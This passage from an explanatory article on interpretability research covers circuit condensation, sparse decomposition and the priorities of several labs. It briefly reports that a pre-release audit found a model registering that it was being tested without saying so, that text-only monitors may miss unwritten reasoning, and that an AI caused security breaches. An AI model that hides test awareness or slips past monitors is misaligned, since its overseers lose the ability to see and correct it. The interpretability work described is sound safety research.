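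Training the adapter to match all of the predictions, not just the right answers, makes it harder for the adapter to learn a new, unrelated way of doing the task. The condensed circuits also remained informative about the original model, predicting its mistakes better than circuits of the same size from the unchanged model in 10 of the 11 settings that allowed a comparison. In the condensed John-and-Mary circuit, 17 of 24 heads had known roles, compared with 25 of 61 in a circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model. Senthil Kumar describes the condensed circuit as a sufficient part of the known mechanism, not a reconstruction of it.

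Some checks are practical only on small circuits. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit's 13 connections, but a circuit with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, too many to test. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of 19 condensed circuits and found that 11 had no smaller subset that still worked.

Circuits shrank about 18-fold on average for the John-and-Mary task and for continuing repeated text, but only 2.7-fold for completing Python documentation. The largest models had about 4 billion parameters. Each connection in these circuits joins whole attention heads or MLP blocks, so even a circuit with a dozen connections doesn't explain the computation inside each head or block. Gao and colleagues' circuits, by contrast, go down to single weights.

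The table compares these two methods with the sparse-attention training described earlier.

| Method | What it preserves | What it changes | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Approximate output of each replaced matrix | Splits each matrix into new units | 27 billion parameters, one matrix at a time |
| Circuit Condensation | Original weights, task accuracy and general prediction | Adds weights that reroute one behaviour | About 4 billion |
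| Sparse-attention training | Prediction loss, within a set limit | Retrains the model to use few attention edges | 7 billion |

All three keep a closer link to a particular dense model than a separately trained sparse model can. They also work at much larger scales, though none explains a large model as completely as Gao and colleagues explained the string-closing circuit.

### What the laboratories are working on

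Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully explaining neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey reports that over the past year it has moved towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that only read a model's text may miss more. The team also investigates why models misbehave, which requires answers about the particular model involved.

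*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into text. The researchers train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The descriptions show what information a model holds at one point, not the steps that produced it, but they come from the production model itself, so researchers don't have to extrapolate from a smaller one.

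Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well.

OpenAI's main public statement on sparse circuits is still its November 2025 announcement, in which it called the work "a very ambitious bet" and a complement to the study of dense networks. The company has since shown interest in a more direct approach. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested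 in Cammarata's work.

Cammarata claims that most neurons remain readable in dense models with up to trillions of parameters. Trillions of parameters is about 100,000 times the number of nonzero weights at which Gao and colleagues' circuits remain readable. Understanding a neuron is a smaller achievement than tracing a complete circuit, but it doesn't require a second model or the assumption that two models compute in the same way.
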